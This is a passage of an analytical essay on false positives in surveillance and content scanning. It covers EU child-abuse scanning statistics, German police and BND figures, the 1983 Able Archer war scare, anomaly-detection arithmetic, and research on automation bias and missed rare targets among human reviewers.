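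Yubo identified 4,484 cases in 2024. If that figure counts only the cases that moderators confirmed, the software raised about 5,150 flags, of which about 670 were unconfirmed. The same calculation for 2023, when Yubo suspended 7,720 accounts, gives about 1,930 unconfirmed flags.

Other services could not expect the same precision from Yubo's software, because grooming is probably more common on Yubo, where strangers meet teenagers, than in ordinary email. If grooming were ten times rarer on another service, and the classifier kept the same recall and false positive rate, it would raise about 130 false flags for every 87 correct ones, instead of 13. About 60% of its flags would be wrong.

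The Commission also cites a review of published experiments in which machine learning detected grooming with an accuracy of up to 92%. This is overall accuracy, not precision. If one conversation in 10,000 is grooming, and a classifier correctly identifies 92% of both grooming and innocent conversations, about one flag in 870 would be correct.

NCMEC's grooming reports concerning the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024, while the number of images, videos and other files in its EU reports fell from 5.24 million to 2.65 million. Users may have prompted some of the grooming reports, but to the extent that software did, the fastest growth is in the kind of detection with the highest measured error rate.

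### What reaches the German police

NCMEC forwards reports about Germany to the federal criminal police, the BKA, whose staff check whether each one is relevant under German criminal law. In 2024 the BKA received 205,728 reports and found 106,353 of them relevant and the other 48% irrelevant, according to the German interior ministry's press release *Sexueller Missbrauch von Kindern* (2025).

The count of relevant reports for 2023 comes from a parliamentary question printed in the Bundesregierung's *Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder* (2025). The totals for 2023 and 2025 and the monthly figures for 2026 come from official replies that the German news site netzpolitik.org published in full in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (2026).

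| Period | Reports from NCMEC | Relevant under German law | Not relevant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 180,287 | 89,336 | 50% |
| 2024 | 205,728 | 106,353 | 48% |
| 2025 | 220,141 | more than 100,000 | about 52% |
| January to May 2026 | 91,242 | about 60% | about 40% |

The police have published less exact figures for 2025. The BKA's July 2026 press release, *Keine Entwarnung*, mentions "over 100,000" relevant reports. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against message scanning, says 52% of reports were irrelevant, citing the BKA. Security.NL's *Duitse politie* gives his count of irrelevant reports as 113,000, which is roughly consistent with that share. The irrelevant share varies considerably and was 47% in January 2026 and 33% in February.

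A report can be irrelevant even when the software made no mistake. American companies decide what to report under American law and their own rules, so a reviewer can be right to report a picture that a German officer correctly finds breaks no German law. Sweden also told the Commission that not all the reports it receives reflect crimes under Swedish law. Some reports come from the public or from user complaints, without any scanning.

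Most of the reports police receive may not come from the scanning that the Commission's error rates describe. Google told the Commission that it sent NCMEC 508 reports in 2024 under the EU rules, which cover services such as messaging and email. Yet the Czech Republic alone received 1,439 reports originating from Google that year. Instagram and Facebook, both owned by Meta, accounted for 72% of the Czech total. Google's 0.54% error rate is therefore no guide to how many of the reports reaching police are mistaken.

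A relevant report may concern someone with no sexual interest in children. The German government gives the examples of a person whose phone automatically saved an illegal picture from a chat group, and of parents who find such a picture on their child's phone and forward it to the school as a warning. Minors make up about half of the suspects in German cases involving abuse images, and the BKA notes that they often filmed themselves or passed pictures on without thinking. If scanning is meant to catch adults who abuse children, many relevant reports do not serve that purpose.

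The police can also be wrong about what is illegal. Meister (2026), in *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist*, described how the BKA accused a hosting company of distributing child abuse material, but the material was two legal YouTube videos. The BKA had evidently not checked them, and it admitted the mistake only after Meister asked.

### Four different error rates

The quoted figures have different numerators and denominators, so putting them in order from best to worst makes no sense.

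| Figure | Counts | Out of | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54% (Google), 13% (Yubo) | Flags that reviewers did not confirm | All flags | Precision of the software |
| 0.12% (Meta) | Items restored after an appeal | All items acted on | Mistakes that users contested successfully |
| 48% (German police) | Reports with no crime under German law | All reports received | The whole chain, from company rules to national law |
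| 1 in 50 billion (PhotoDNA) | Chance matches | Apparently comparisons of unrelated pictures | The hashing method |

Only Yubo's 13% measures a classifier's performance on real messages. Google's rate is calculated the same way but applies to hash matching. Neither figure is a false positive rate, and neither measures how much abuse the software missed. Both depend on moderators who knew the software had flagged what they were reviewing, which may have made them more likely to confirm the flag.

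Meta's error figure is the least informative of the five, although Meta found 1.5 million items in the EU in 2024, far more than the other four companies together. The figure includes only errors that users appealed successfully, and users appealed about 5% of the decisions. Someone who has lost an account over a suspicion of this kind may be too frightened or ashamed to appeal. LinkedIn calculated its error rate by dividing reversed decisions by appeals. It had none of either, so the rate was undefined, but LinkedIn reported it as 0%.

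### The Commission and its critics

The European Commission concluded that reviewers "overwhelmingly" confirm what the software flags, that thousands of children have been identified, and that companies have removed millions of images and videos from circulation. It found the data insufficient to determine definitively whether these results justify the intrusion into private messages. It rejected any test based on the number of children rescued, given how much harm abuse does to each child, and added that there were "no indications" that the rules were disproportionate.

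Google's results support the first of these claims for known images. But Google flagged only 1,834 items, compared with Meta's 1.5 million, and there is no confirmation rate for Meta. The only evidence on new images and grooming comes from Yubo, where moderators dismissed about one flag in eight.

The reported number of identified children may overstate how many were identified through scanning. EU countries reported 22,473 for 2024, including 19,344 from Germany. According to BKA figures, the German number is exactly the total number of minors whom police there recorded as victims of sexual abuse that year, whether or not the internet was involved. The Commission warns that the German figure may include cases unrelated to the internet, and it does not claim to know how many children the scanning helped to identify. Austria counted only children identified through NCMEC reports and found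 six, in a year when it received 18,276 reports. Its count may understate the benefit of scanning, since a picture sent in Austria may show a child who lives elsewhere.

Investigators value the reports. Catherine de Bolle, the head of the EU police agency Europol, said in March 2026 that it had processed 1.1 million of them for 24 European countries in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. But this figure measures workload and doesn't show how many of the reports were useful.

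In *Chat control evaluation report*, Breyer accuses the Commission of concluding that the law is acceptable because the data are too poor to show that it is harmful. He thinks legislators who suspend a fundamental right have to prove that doing so is necessary and effective, and he points out that the Commission could not link convictions to companies' reports. He also objects that no company supplied information on whether it scans in the least intrusive way, although the rules demand this.

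He is right about the proportionality argument. A lack of evidence against the rules means little when countries and companies have not collected the evidence. But the same problem applies to his own claim that scanning produces "noise". Missing conviction data cannot show that the reports are useless, and 106,353 relevant reports in one year are a lot of leads.

His treatment of the error rates is less careful. He cites the German police and a former EU commissioner for an "actual error rate" of 50–75%, which treats every legally irrelevant report as a technical failure. The German figure for 2024 was 48%. He also takes the Commission's remark that the statistics leave out human review to mean that the software is even less accurate than they suggest. But Google's and Yubo's figures already describe the software alone, and review should remove errors before a report goes out, so their reports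 should contain fewer errors than the figures suggest. Security.NL is wrong to describe his 113,000 irrelevant reports as a count of private photos, videos and chats wrongly shared with the police, because some reports concern public posts and a single report can contain several files.

His complaint about Yubo is better supported. He writes that its errors affect thousands of innocent users, and the estimates above come to about 2,600 flags that led to no action over two years. Company staff may have read those private conversations even if no report reached the police.

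### What would settle the argument

Part of the dispute is about values, which data can't settle. Breyer would object to scanning everyone's messages even if the software made no mistakes. But data could show how often the software is wrong and what the reports achieve.

To answer the first question, each company would have to publish the number of items scanned, flagged and confirmed, separately for known images, new images and grooming. Reviewers would also have to check a random sample of flagged and unflagged messages without knowing which had been flagged. For grooming, the sample would have to be very large or come from places where grooming is relatively common, since a small one would probably contain no real case. This would give the false positive rate and some idea of recall, which no company has reported.

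The BKA would then have to record why each irrelevant report was irrelevant and which company and technology it came from. Breyer's term "false alarm" would be accurate if most of these reports contained holiday and family photos. But if most contained sexual material that American companies must report and German law permits, the software would be working as intended, and the remedy would be to change what companies send to Germany.

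It is harder to measure what the reports achieve, because police might have identified some of the same children and offenders without them. The lapse of the EU rules in April 2026 provided no clear test, because Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would keep scanning on other legal grounds. Monthly reports to the BKA fell from 18,969 in March to 14,351 in May, but the BKA could not connect the drop to the change in the law.

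Even without an experiment, police could follow each report to its outcome and record whether it led them to a child victim, a conviction or an innocent person. Denmark comes closest to doing this. It received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases. Sweden and Estonia count the convictions that result from NCMEC reports. Germany, which has more reports than any other EU country, cannot count these convictions because its national statistics on prosecutors and courts do not break down case outcomes by offence.

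## Why traffic peaks and other anomalies are mistaken for threats

Security staff often use anomaly detection to monitor how much traffic a channel carries. The software raises a flag, called an alarm, when traffic is much higher than expected.

### From a message count to an alarm

The software first needs a baseline, the normal message count for a given period. Traffic differs between day and night and between weekdays and weekends, so a sensible operator keeps a separate baseline for each hour of the week. If a channel has averaged 400 messages between ten and eleven on Tuesday mornings, the baseline for that hour is 400.

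The software also needs the expected spread, which is how far counts normally differ from the baseline. This is usually measured by the standard deviation. If counts follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about two-thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the average. If people sent messages independently of one another, the counts would follow the Poisson distribution that Pollanen used, and the standard deviation would be the square root of the average, which is 20 here.

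The operator then chooses an alarm limit. Four standard deviations above the baseline is 400 + 4 × 20 = 480 messages. Under the normal curve, an ordinary count exceeds that limit about once in 31,600 checks. For a single channel checked every hour, that means one chance alarm every three and a half years or so. But an operator with 100,000 channels makes 2.4 million checks a day:

100,000 × 24 × 0.0000317 ≈ 76 chance alarms a day

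This assumes that the operator has the right spread, which is easy to underestimate. People do not send messages independently, since one message prompts a reply and a joke in a group chat prompts twenty. Suppose the true standard deviation is 40. The limit of 480 is then only two standard deviations above the baseline, and 2.3% of ordinary counts exceed it:

100,000 × 24 × 0.02275 ≈ 55,000 chance alarms a day

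Underestimating the spread by a factor of two has multiplied the alarms by more than 700. Real traffic can produce even more alarms, because very high counts tend to be more common than the normal curve predicts.

The operator can get back to 76 alarms a day by raising the limit to 560, but will then miss more attacks. The software would catch about 69% of attacks that add 100 messages to the hour if the limit were 480, but only about 7% if it were 560.

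### One cause, many alarms

Chance explains some false alarms, but many peaks are real and have innocent causes. People send greetings at midnight on New Year's Eve and phone relatives after an earthquake. Traffic drops during a network outage, then peaks when service returns, as phones reconnect and delayed messages go out together. Spammers can send millions of messages in an hour. A military exercise can produce the same kinds of messages as a real crisis. A software update may make every phone contact its server twice as often, or change how the operator counts messages, so traffic seems to jump although nobody has sent anything extra.

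These causes usually affect many channels at once, whereas the calculation of 76 alarms treated each channel separately. If a power cut raises traffic on 1,000 channels in the same hour, the operator gets 1,000 alarms when chance would produce about three. An analyst can safely rule out coincidence, but the alarms have a single cause, and the analyst cannot tell from their number whether that cause is hostile.

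Bayes' theorem shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a traffic peak occurs on half of all attack days and on 2% of ordinary days, and that an attack happens on one day in 10,000. The probability of an attack on a day with a peak is

0.5 × 0.0001 / (0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0025

or 0.25%. The peak has made an attack about 25 times as likely as before, which may justify a closer look, but 399 out of 400 such peaks are innocent.

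Suppose two other monitoring systems also raise alarms, each with the same error rates. If the three systems' errors are independent, the second alarm raises the probability of an attack to 5.9% and the third raises it to 61%. If all three systems always react to the same events, the second and third alarms add no information and the probability stays at 0.25%. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence in that case will think an attack is more likely than not when the odds are about 400 to 1 against it.

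### Germany's 37 million hits

In 2010 Germany's foreign intelligence agency, the BND, used more than 15,000 search terms to look for signs of terrorism, arms dealing and people smuggling in international communications. The number of communications these terms picked out rose more than fivefold that year, to about 37 million. The agency judged only 213 of them relevant, or about one in 175,000, according to the parliamentary oversight committee's figures in the Bundestag's *Bericht gemäß § 14 Absatz 1 Satz 2 des Gesetzes zur Beschränkung* (2012).

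| Year | Picked out by selectors | Judged relevant | Hits for each relevant one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2009 | 6,841,725 | 278 | 24,600 |
| 2010 | 37,338,517 | 213 | 175,000 |
| 2011 | 2,875,000 | 290 | 9,900 |
| 2012 | 851,691 | 288 | 3,000 |

Between 2009 and 2010, the number of hits rose nearly sixfold, but the number of relevant communications about terrorism fell from 69 to 29. The number of hits was therefore a misleading measure of the terrorist threat.

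The committee attributed much of the increase to spam. Some search terms were everyday words or words in the news, which spam often contains. The committee cited general estimates that spam made up about 90% of international email. The figures for people smuggling fit this explanation. The search terms picked out 45,655 communications, all but 56 of them emails, but the four relevant ones were all voice calls. For terrorism, emails made up more than 99.9% of the hits, and the committee listed no emails among the 29 relevant communications.

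Spam may not have been the whole cause. WSWS (2012), a socialist news site, pointed out that the world's spam grew by less than a third, from about 73 trillion messages in 2009 to 95 trillion in 2010. That is far too little to explain a fivefold increase if the mix of spam stayed the same. But a few large spam campaigns that copied news headlines could have changed the mix, producing millions of extra hits without adding much to the world total. The committee also reported that hits on terrorism terms surged in the first half of 2010 and then gradually declined, as one would expect if a wave of spam had caused them.

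A German lawyer took the matter to court. He had often emailed clients and colleagues abroad in 2010, and he argued that neither spam nor additional search terms could explain the rise. He suspected that the BND had expanded its capacity or searched for common words such as "Atom" or "Bombe". The Federal Administrative Court rejected his claim as inadmissible in *Rechtsschutz gegen Anordnung einer strategischen Beschränkung des Telekommunikationsverkehrs durch den Bundesnachrichtendienst* (2014), because he could not show that the agency had captured any of his emails. The court therefore never decided whether spam explained the rise.

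The court also refused to obtain the uncensored search terms. It reasoned that the BND captures a message when a network operator copies the data stream to the agency, before any search, so the terms could not show whether the lawyer's emails were in the stream. Logs might have helped, but the law requires the agency to delete them at the end of the following year. Logs from 2010 were due for deletion by the end of 2011, about six weeks before the committee published its figures.

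In 2011 the number of hits fell to 2.9 million. Committee members attributed the drop to better surveillance techniques, according to DW's *Data monitoring* (2013). The end of a spam wave would also have reduced the total, but probably only to about the 2009 level, and the 2011 figure was less than half of that. This suggests the BND had also improved its selection.

The change was greatest for terrorism. Hits fell from 10.2 million in 2010 to 1,804 in 2012, while relevant communications rose from 29 to 137, so the BND found more of what it wanted with far fewer false positives. By 2012 fewer than 100 of its roughly 1,100 terrorism selectors concerned the content of messages, and the rest were technical identifiers. These figures are an imperfect measure of performance, because the BND itself decided what was relevant and nobody knows how many relevant communications it missed.

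### RYaN, the Soviet search for signs of war

Soviet leaders had a strong reason to worry about missing a real attack. Germany's invasion in 1941 had caught the country unprepared, and the senior commanders of the early 1980s had lived through it. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, hoped a project called RYaN would warn of a surprise nuclear strike. The name comes from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, and some documents call the project VRYAN.

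The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret study for the White House that the US government declassified in 2015, describes the project's computer model. The model compared the strength of the two superpowers using about 40,000 weighted pieces of military, political and economic data. The United States always scored 100. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and preferred 70, but by 1984 its score had fallen to 45. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

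The score looked objective, but it depended on weights KGB specialists had chosen. It also measured Soviet weakness, and the United States could be much stronger without planning to attack. The board found no evidence that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, had based any contingency plans on the model.

The KGB also wanted its officers abroad to look for signs of war preparations. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles draws on East German records to list some of the signs it considered using. They included unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials suddenly leaving dinners, blood donation drives, the evacuation of museums and the mass slaughter of livestock. Each could precede a war, but a budget deadline can also fill a car park, and farmers slaughter herds to stop disease. Officers had to record normal activity before they could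 tell what was unusual, and many of the signs were probably too rare to have a useful baseline.

The reporting system made matters worse. In 1983 Moscow demanded a report every two weeks, even from officers with nothing new to say. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, none of the political officers working on the project in the KGB's London station believed an attack was imminent. The station nevertheless sent alarming reports, partly to satisfy Moscow. If other stations did the same, their reports would have seemed to confirm one another even though Moscow's demand had prompted them all.

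Moscow told its KGB stations that nuclear consultations within NATO were probably one of the stages of immediate preparation for an attack. In late October 1983 the United States invaded Grenada, a Caribbean member of the Commonwealth, and histories of the period describe a surge in encrypted messages between London and Washington. The British government had objected to the invasion, so the two governments had plenty to discuss. An observer who could count the messages but not read them could have mistaken the surge for a nuclear consultation, though it is unclear whether the KGB did.

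### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, its annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence routinely monitored the exercise and would have had earlier ones to compare it with, but this time NATO tried out new procedures for messages between headquarters and lower units. In messages sent before the exercise, NATO also moved its forces, on paper, from normal readiness through several stages of alert, whereas in earlier years they had been on general alert throughout.

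The National Security Archive (2013), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, quotes a 1984 US intelligence estimate that this Able Archer exercise was also larger than previous ones. The group says it was the last part of a bigger series of exercises, in which 170 flights carried 19,000 US soldiers to Europe under radio silence. Unusual radio silence is also an anomaly, and attackers may stop using their radios too.

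The Soviet side flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archer exercises. It put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert, suspended most other flights from 4 to 10 November and moved some nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. The KGB ordered its stations in Western Europe to report on alerts at US bases. By 11 November the Soviet alert appeared to be over.

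### How close was it to war?

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the Soviet military may have seriously feared a real attack under cover of the exercise. It also acknowledged that the depth of this fear was hard to gauge and that US intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war. Popular accounts tend to be more dramatic, as the title of The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* shows.

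Miles thinks there was no near miss. He traces most of the evidence of a near miss to four versions of Oleg Gordievsky's recollections. Gordievsky was a KGB officer in London secretly working for Britain. The documents he smuggled out confirm that RYaN existed, but none connects it to Able Archer. The records Miles found in the archives of former Soviet allies contain no sign that policymakers considered the possibility of a surprise attack during the exercise, or a Soviet strike to forestall one. Soviet officials' memoirs do not mention Able Archer, though several describe the downing of a Korean airliner that September as a grave crisis.

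The two accounts also disagree about RYaN itself. The board wrote that the KGB's model had been running since 1979 and sent monthly reports to the Politburo. Miles describes a research project that was far from ready. Barely a month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told his East German counterparts that the central decisions about it had not yet been made, and the list of 292 indicators was not final until 1986. The accounts may partly be describing different things, since a model that compares national strength could have been working while the system for analysing warning signs was still being developed.

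Miles has the better evidence on whether the leaders came close to ordering an attack, because his sources include records from inside the Soviet alliance. Those records are not conclusive, since the KGB's own archives remain largely closed and commanders can be frightened without their political leaders knowing. The heightened alert of Soviet air units is harder to dismiss. US analysts reported it too in their 1984 estimate, even though they believed strongly that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. The evidence therefore supports a local false alarm, or at least a costly precaution, much better than it supports the claim that the world was close to war.

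The Soviet alert was itself an anomaly that American analysts had to interpret. According to the National Security Archive, CIA director William Casey warned President Reagan in June 1984 of a "rather stunning array of indicators" of growing Soviet aggressiveness. Casey argued that bluffs are usually cheap and the Soviet military measures had been expensive, which suggested that some of the fear was genuine. The next day, the analysts mainly responsible for the 1984 estimate urged Casey to make clear that he saw no immediate danger of hostile Soviet action.

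The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board mainly criticised how the analysts reached their conclusion. The analysts had settled on the explanation they thought most likely, that the Soviet Union was making propaganda, and explained away whatever did not fit. The board wanted them to set out each plausible explanation and estimate both how likely it was and how much harm would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. Under this approach, even an unlikely explanation can justify precautions. The precautions need not be military, since a government that thinks its rival may be frightened can reduce the danger by making its exercises less threatening.

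During the exercise, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, Leonard Perroots, saw the Soviet alert and advised against raising the readiness of US forces. The board thought this was right, but said he and his colleagues had acted on instinct, because nobody had told them what the Soviet moves might mean. If US forces had raised their readiness, KGB officers watching US bases for signs of preparation would have found a real one.

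### Telling one peak from another

Historians disagree about what people feared during Able Archer. Other anomalies are easier to study because researchers know what happened and can check whether it was visible in the traffic.

Bagrow, Wang and Barabási, in *Collective Response of Human Populations to Large-Scale Emergencies* (2011), used mobile phone records to compare eight emergencies, including bombings and earthquakes, with eight harmless events such as concerts and sports matches. The emergencies produced sharp peaks in calls, limited in both area and time. News of them also spread much further, as witnesses called friends and relatives, who then called others. The pattern of who calls whom can therefore help distinguish a disaster from a festival, even though the number of calls would rise in both cases.

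This study started from known events and looked for their traces, so it could not show how many alarms a system would raise on days when nothing had happened. In *Spatiotemporal Detection of Unusual Human Population Behavior Using Mobile Phone Data* (2015), Dobra, Williams and Eagle instead searched phone records from Rwanda for unusual days and places, then compared the results with a database of known events. Their method detected floods, earthquakes, protests and violence against civilians, but also religious and official holidays. Calls and movement sometimes rose and sometimes fell in response to serious events, so a system that looks only for peaks would miss an emergency that makes people call less.

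A flood of requests to a website may be a flash crowd (a sudden rush of ordinary visitors) or a denial-of-service attack, in which somebody tries to overload the site. Jung, Krishnamurthy and Rabinovich compared server records of both in *Flash Crowds and Denial of Service Attacks* (2002). Many flash-crowd visitors came from networks that had used the site before, while attack traffic came mostly from networks new to it. Each flash-crowd visitor also sent fewer requests as the site slowed down, but the attacking machines did not cut back in the same way.

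An operator who checks where requests come from and how the senders behave can turn away many attackers without blocking a crowd of readers. This works less well against an attacker who knows about the checks. Someone who controls infected home computers can send requests from networks that regularly use the site, and can program each machine to slow down when the site does.

### Remedies and their limits

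Operators can prevent many of these errors. The simplest remedy is a calendar of holidays, big matches, planned software updates and exercises. The software can then allow for more traffic on those days, or an analyst can check the calendar before reacting to an alarm.

A calendar of scheduled events cannot include unexpected ones, and attackers can time a strike to coincide with a scheduled event. Soviet planners knew that Able Archer was an annual exercise. But their own war plans often used exercises as cover for an offensive, and Soviet forces had entered Czechoslovakia in 1968 under cover of one, so knowing that Able Archer was an exercise did not rule out an attack. If a monitoring system ignores alarms during exercises, an attack that begins during one is the most likely to go unnoticed.

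Operators can also use baselines that a few extreme counts cannot distort. Suppose a channel carried 380, 395, 400 and 420 messages in the same hour of four past weeks, and 2,000 in a fifth week because of spam. The average is 719, and an alarm limit four standard deviations above it would be about 3,580, so the software would miss almost any attack. The median (the middle value) is only 400, and a limit calculated with a matching median-based measure of spread would be about 520.

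Such a baseline reacts slowly to lasting change. If new software permanently doubles the traffic, the alarms will continue until about half of the counts in the baseline were recorded after the update. A baseline that adjusts quickly avoids this, but it lets a patient attacker increase traffic a little each week until the monitoring software treats the attack as normal.

When many alarms occur together, the operator can group them and investigate them as one event. This saves time and keeps analysts from mistaking the number of alarms for the strength of the evidence. But a real attack may coincide with a holiday or an outage, or cause the outage, and attributing every alarm to one innocent explanation would hide the attack.

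The best remedy is to look for independent corroboration, meaning evidence that the innocent cause of the peak would not also produce. If messages surge after a power cut, counting the same messages again does not help, but the electricity company can confirm the power cut. In the German case, filtering out spam before counting hits would have helped more than adding another list of words. For RYaN, one report from an officer who was free to write that nothing was happening would have been more useful than several from officers who felt they had to report something.

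Sometimes, though, there is very little time to check. Soviet planners calculated that the Pershing II missiles NATO began deploying in late 1983 would cut their warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The missiles probably could not have reached Moscow from their bases in West Germany, but the Soviet side credited them with a longer range. Leaders who believe they have eight minutes cannot wait while an analyst spends a day finding out why message traffic has risen, so they must decide on whatever evidence they already have.

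## What human reviewers can and cannot check

Operators of screening systems often promise that a person checks each flag before anything happens to anyone. How well this protects people depends on how much time the reviewer has and what evidence comes with the flag.

### How many people it would take

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, uses a figure from earlier research on security staffing of 12 alerts an hour per analyst, or 96 in an eight-hour shift. In the earlier example, 10 billion messages produced about 10 million flags a day. Checking them all at this rate would require about 104,000 reviewers on duty every day.

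Working faster reduces the number:

| Time per flag | Flags per eight-hour shift | Reviewers needed for 10 million flags a day |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 minutes | 96 | 104,000 |
| 1 minute | 480 | 21,000 |
| 20 seconds | 1,440 | 6,900 |
| 10 seconds | 2,880 | 3,500 |

A reviewer may be able to recognise a picture in ten seconds, but not read a long conversation and find out who the speakers are. The work would also be dull. With one real threat in every 101,000 flags, a reviewer who spent five minutes on each flag would see a real threat about once every four and a half years.

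Erbacher did a similar calculation for a single campus network, which took in 2.5 terabytes of data a day in 2011. That is about 120 million packets (the small units in which networks carry data) an hour. If an anomaly detector wrongly flagged 0.37% of them, it would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. To review the alarms from this one tool, the network would need almost 37,000 analysts on each shift, or about 147,000 staff in all.

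This exaggerates the workload because it treats every packet as a separate case. One harmless download can involve thousands of packets, and an analyst would dismiss them together. Companies that run such tools also receive far fewer alerts. In a survey of large enterprises that Erbacher cites, 37% of executives said they received more than 10,000 alerts a month, which is about 14 an hour. Their staff could not have handled 443,000 an hour, so companies buy or configure their software to raise roughly as many alerts as their staff can review.

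### Making the pile smaller

An agency with too many flags to review can have its staff read a random sample. A hundred reviewers spending five minutes on each flag could read 9,600 of the 10 million in an eight-hour day. That is enough to measure the system's precision and show that almost all the flags are false, but a daily sample of this size would contain a real threat only about once every ten days.

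Reviewers find more threats when they read the highest-scoring flags first. If half of the day's 99 correctly flagged threats were among the top 9,600 flags, reviewers would have about 50 to find, or one in every 190 flags. NCMEC, the US clearing house for abuse reports, has to rank its work this way. It received 21.3 million reports in 2025 and passed on about 53,000 to the police as urgent, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

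When the number of reviewers is fixed, ranking messages by score has the same effect as raising the threshold until the reviewers can read everything above it. This effective threshold changes with the traffic. A message that a reviewer would have read on a quiet day may go unread on the night of an earthquake, when thousands of unusual messages score higher.

Removing duplicates is safer. In the survey that Erbacher cites, 64% of alerts were redundant. Of the 55.7 million images and videos that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025, about 38% were unique. Once NCMEC's analysts have labelled a file, hash matching recognises later copies, so staff can spend their time on new files. Little can go wrong if the first judgment was right, and the analysts look at a file at least three times before they add its hash to the list that companies use.

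A second model can also triage the flags, sorting them by urgency and discarding those that look innocent. If it discarded 99% of the 10 million, about 1,000 reviewers could handle the rest. Language models are now cheap enough to make this practical. But the second model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and nobody sees the real threats it discards unless someone regularly checks a sample of the discarded flags.

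Security researchers used to make a similar claim about human analysts, who they said could dismiss most false alarms at a glance. Erbacher objects that nobody had validated this. Most papers reported how many false positives a method produced without examining what they were, so readers could not tell whether an analyst would need two seconds or an hour to dismiss one.

### Agreeing with the machine

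Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They had 80 students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation, and gave half of them a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention. The students knew that the aid was usually right and that the gauges were always right.

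Sometimes the aid failed to report a problem visible on the gauges. Students with the aid caught 59% of these problems, while students without it caught 97%. At other times the aid recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, and students followed the advice about 65% of the time. The first kind of error corresponds to a reviewer missing a threat that the software did not flag, and the second to a reviewer confirming a false positive.

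*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who may take such a task more seriously than students in a simulation do. They rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made 12 of them wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

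Language models have the same effect on their users. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 doctors who diagnosed written cases with advice from a chatbot. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases scored 73% on average, while those whose advice contained no errors scored 85%. All of them had taken a course on using AI, so a warning that such systems make mistakes is not enough to prevent this.

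The design of the review task also affects how many errors reviewers catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues gave 2,784 people an annotation task with AI suggestions to check. Some participants had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, which made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Participants who were sceptical of AI found more of the errors than those who liked it. A surveillance agency that makes reviewers justify dismissing a flag, but lets them confirm one with a click, can expect them to confirm too many. If it required a justification only for confirming a flag, reviewers would be more likely to dismiss flags that were correct.

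None of these experiments involved intercepted messages, and the mammogram study differs from surveillance in an important way. A radiologist has the whole image, and later tests can show who was right. Someone reading a flagged joke often has neither the context nor any later proof, so the machine's output can more easily determine the reviewer's decision.

### Missing what is rare

Automation bias is most dangerous when the software is usually right. When it is usually wrong, reviewers get used to dismissing its flags and may dismiss a real threat. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

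Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people often miss targets that rarely appear. Volunteers looked for target objects in cluttered images, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. The researchers varied only how often a target was present.

| Images containing a target | Targets missed |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
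| 1% | 30% |

The prevalence of real threats among the flags a reviewer checks equals the software's precision. If the volunteers' results carried over to a system with 1% precision and 99% recall, the software would flag 99 of every 100 threats, and reviewers would dismiss about 30 of those. The whole system would find about 69% of threats, although its operator might still advertise 99%.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Newly trained airport screeners missed more weapons when few bags contained one. Researchers also slipped mammograms with known cancers into the normal work of a breast screening clinic, where cancer is rare, and had radiologists read the same mammograms in a set where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed more than twice as many of these cancers during normal work.

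People miss rare targets partly because they stop looking sooner when they seldom find anything. Someone who has pressed "no" two hundred times may also press it again out of habit before noticing the target. Letting people correct their last answer reduced the misses in some experiments, but rarity still had a large effect in harder searches. Telling people how likely the next image was to contain a target did not help.

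Frequent practice with feedback helps. Screeners who had just worked through a batch with many targets, and who learned at once whether they were right, missed fewer targets in the ordinary batch that followed. A team that reads 9,600 flags a day could mix in about 1,000 invented threats, so that roughly one item in ten was a threat. Reviewing them would take about a tenth of the team's time. The team could also use them to measure how many threats its reviewers miss, and could plant innocent messages with high scores to measure how often reviewers accept a high score that is wrong.

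The research is mostly about searching pictures, where viewers overlook a visible target. A reviewer who reads a threatening sentence will usually notice the words, but is more likely to misjudge it as a joke, like the last few hundred. Older experiments on people waiting for rare signals suggest that rarity does make observers demand stronger evidence before they respond.

### When reporting is compulsory

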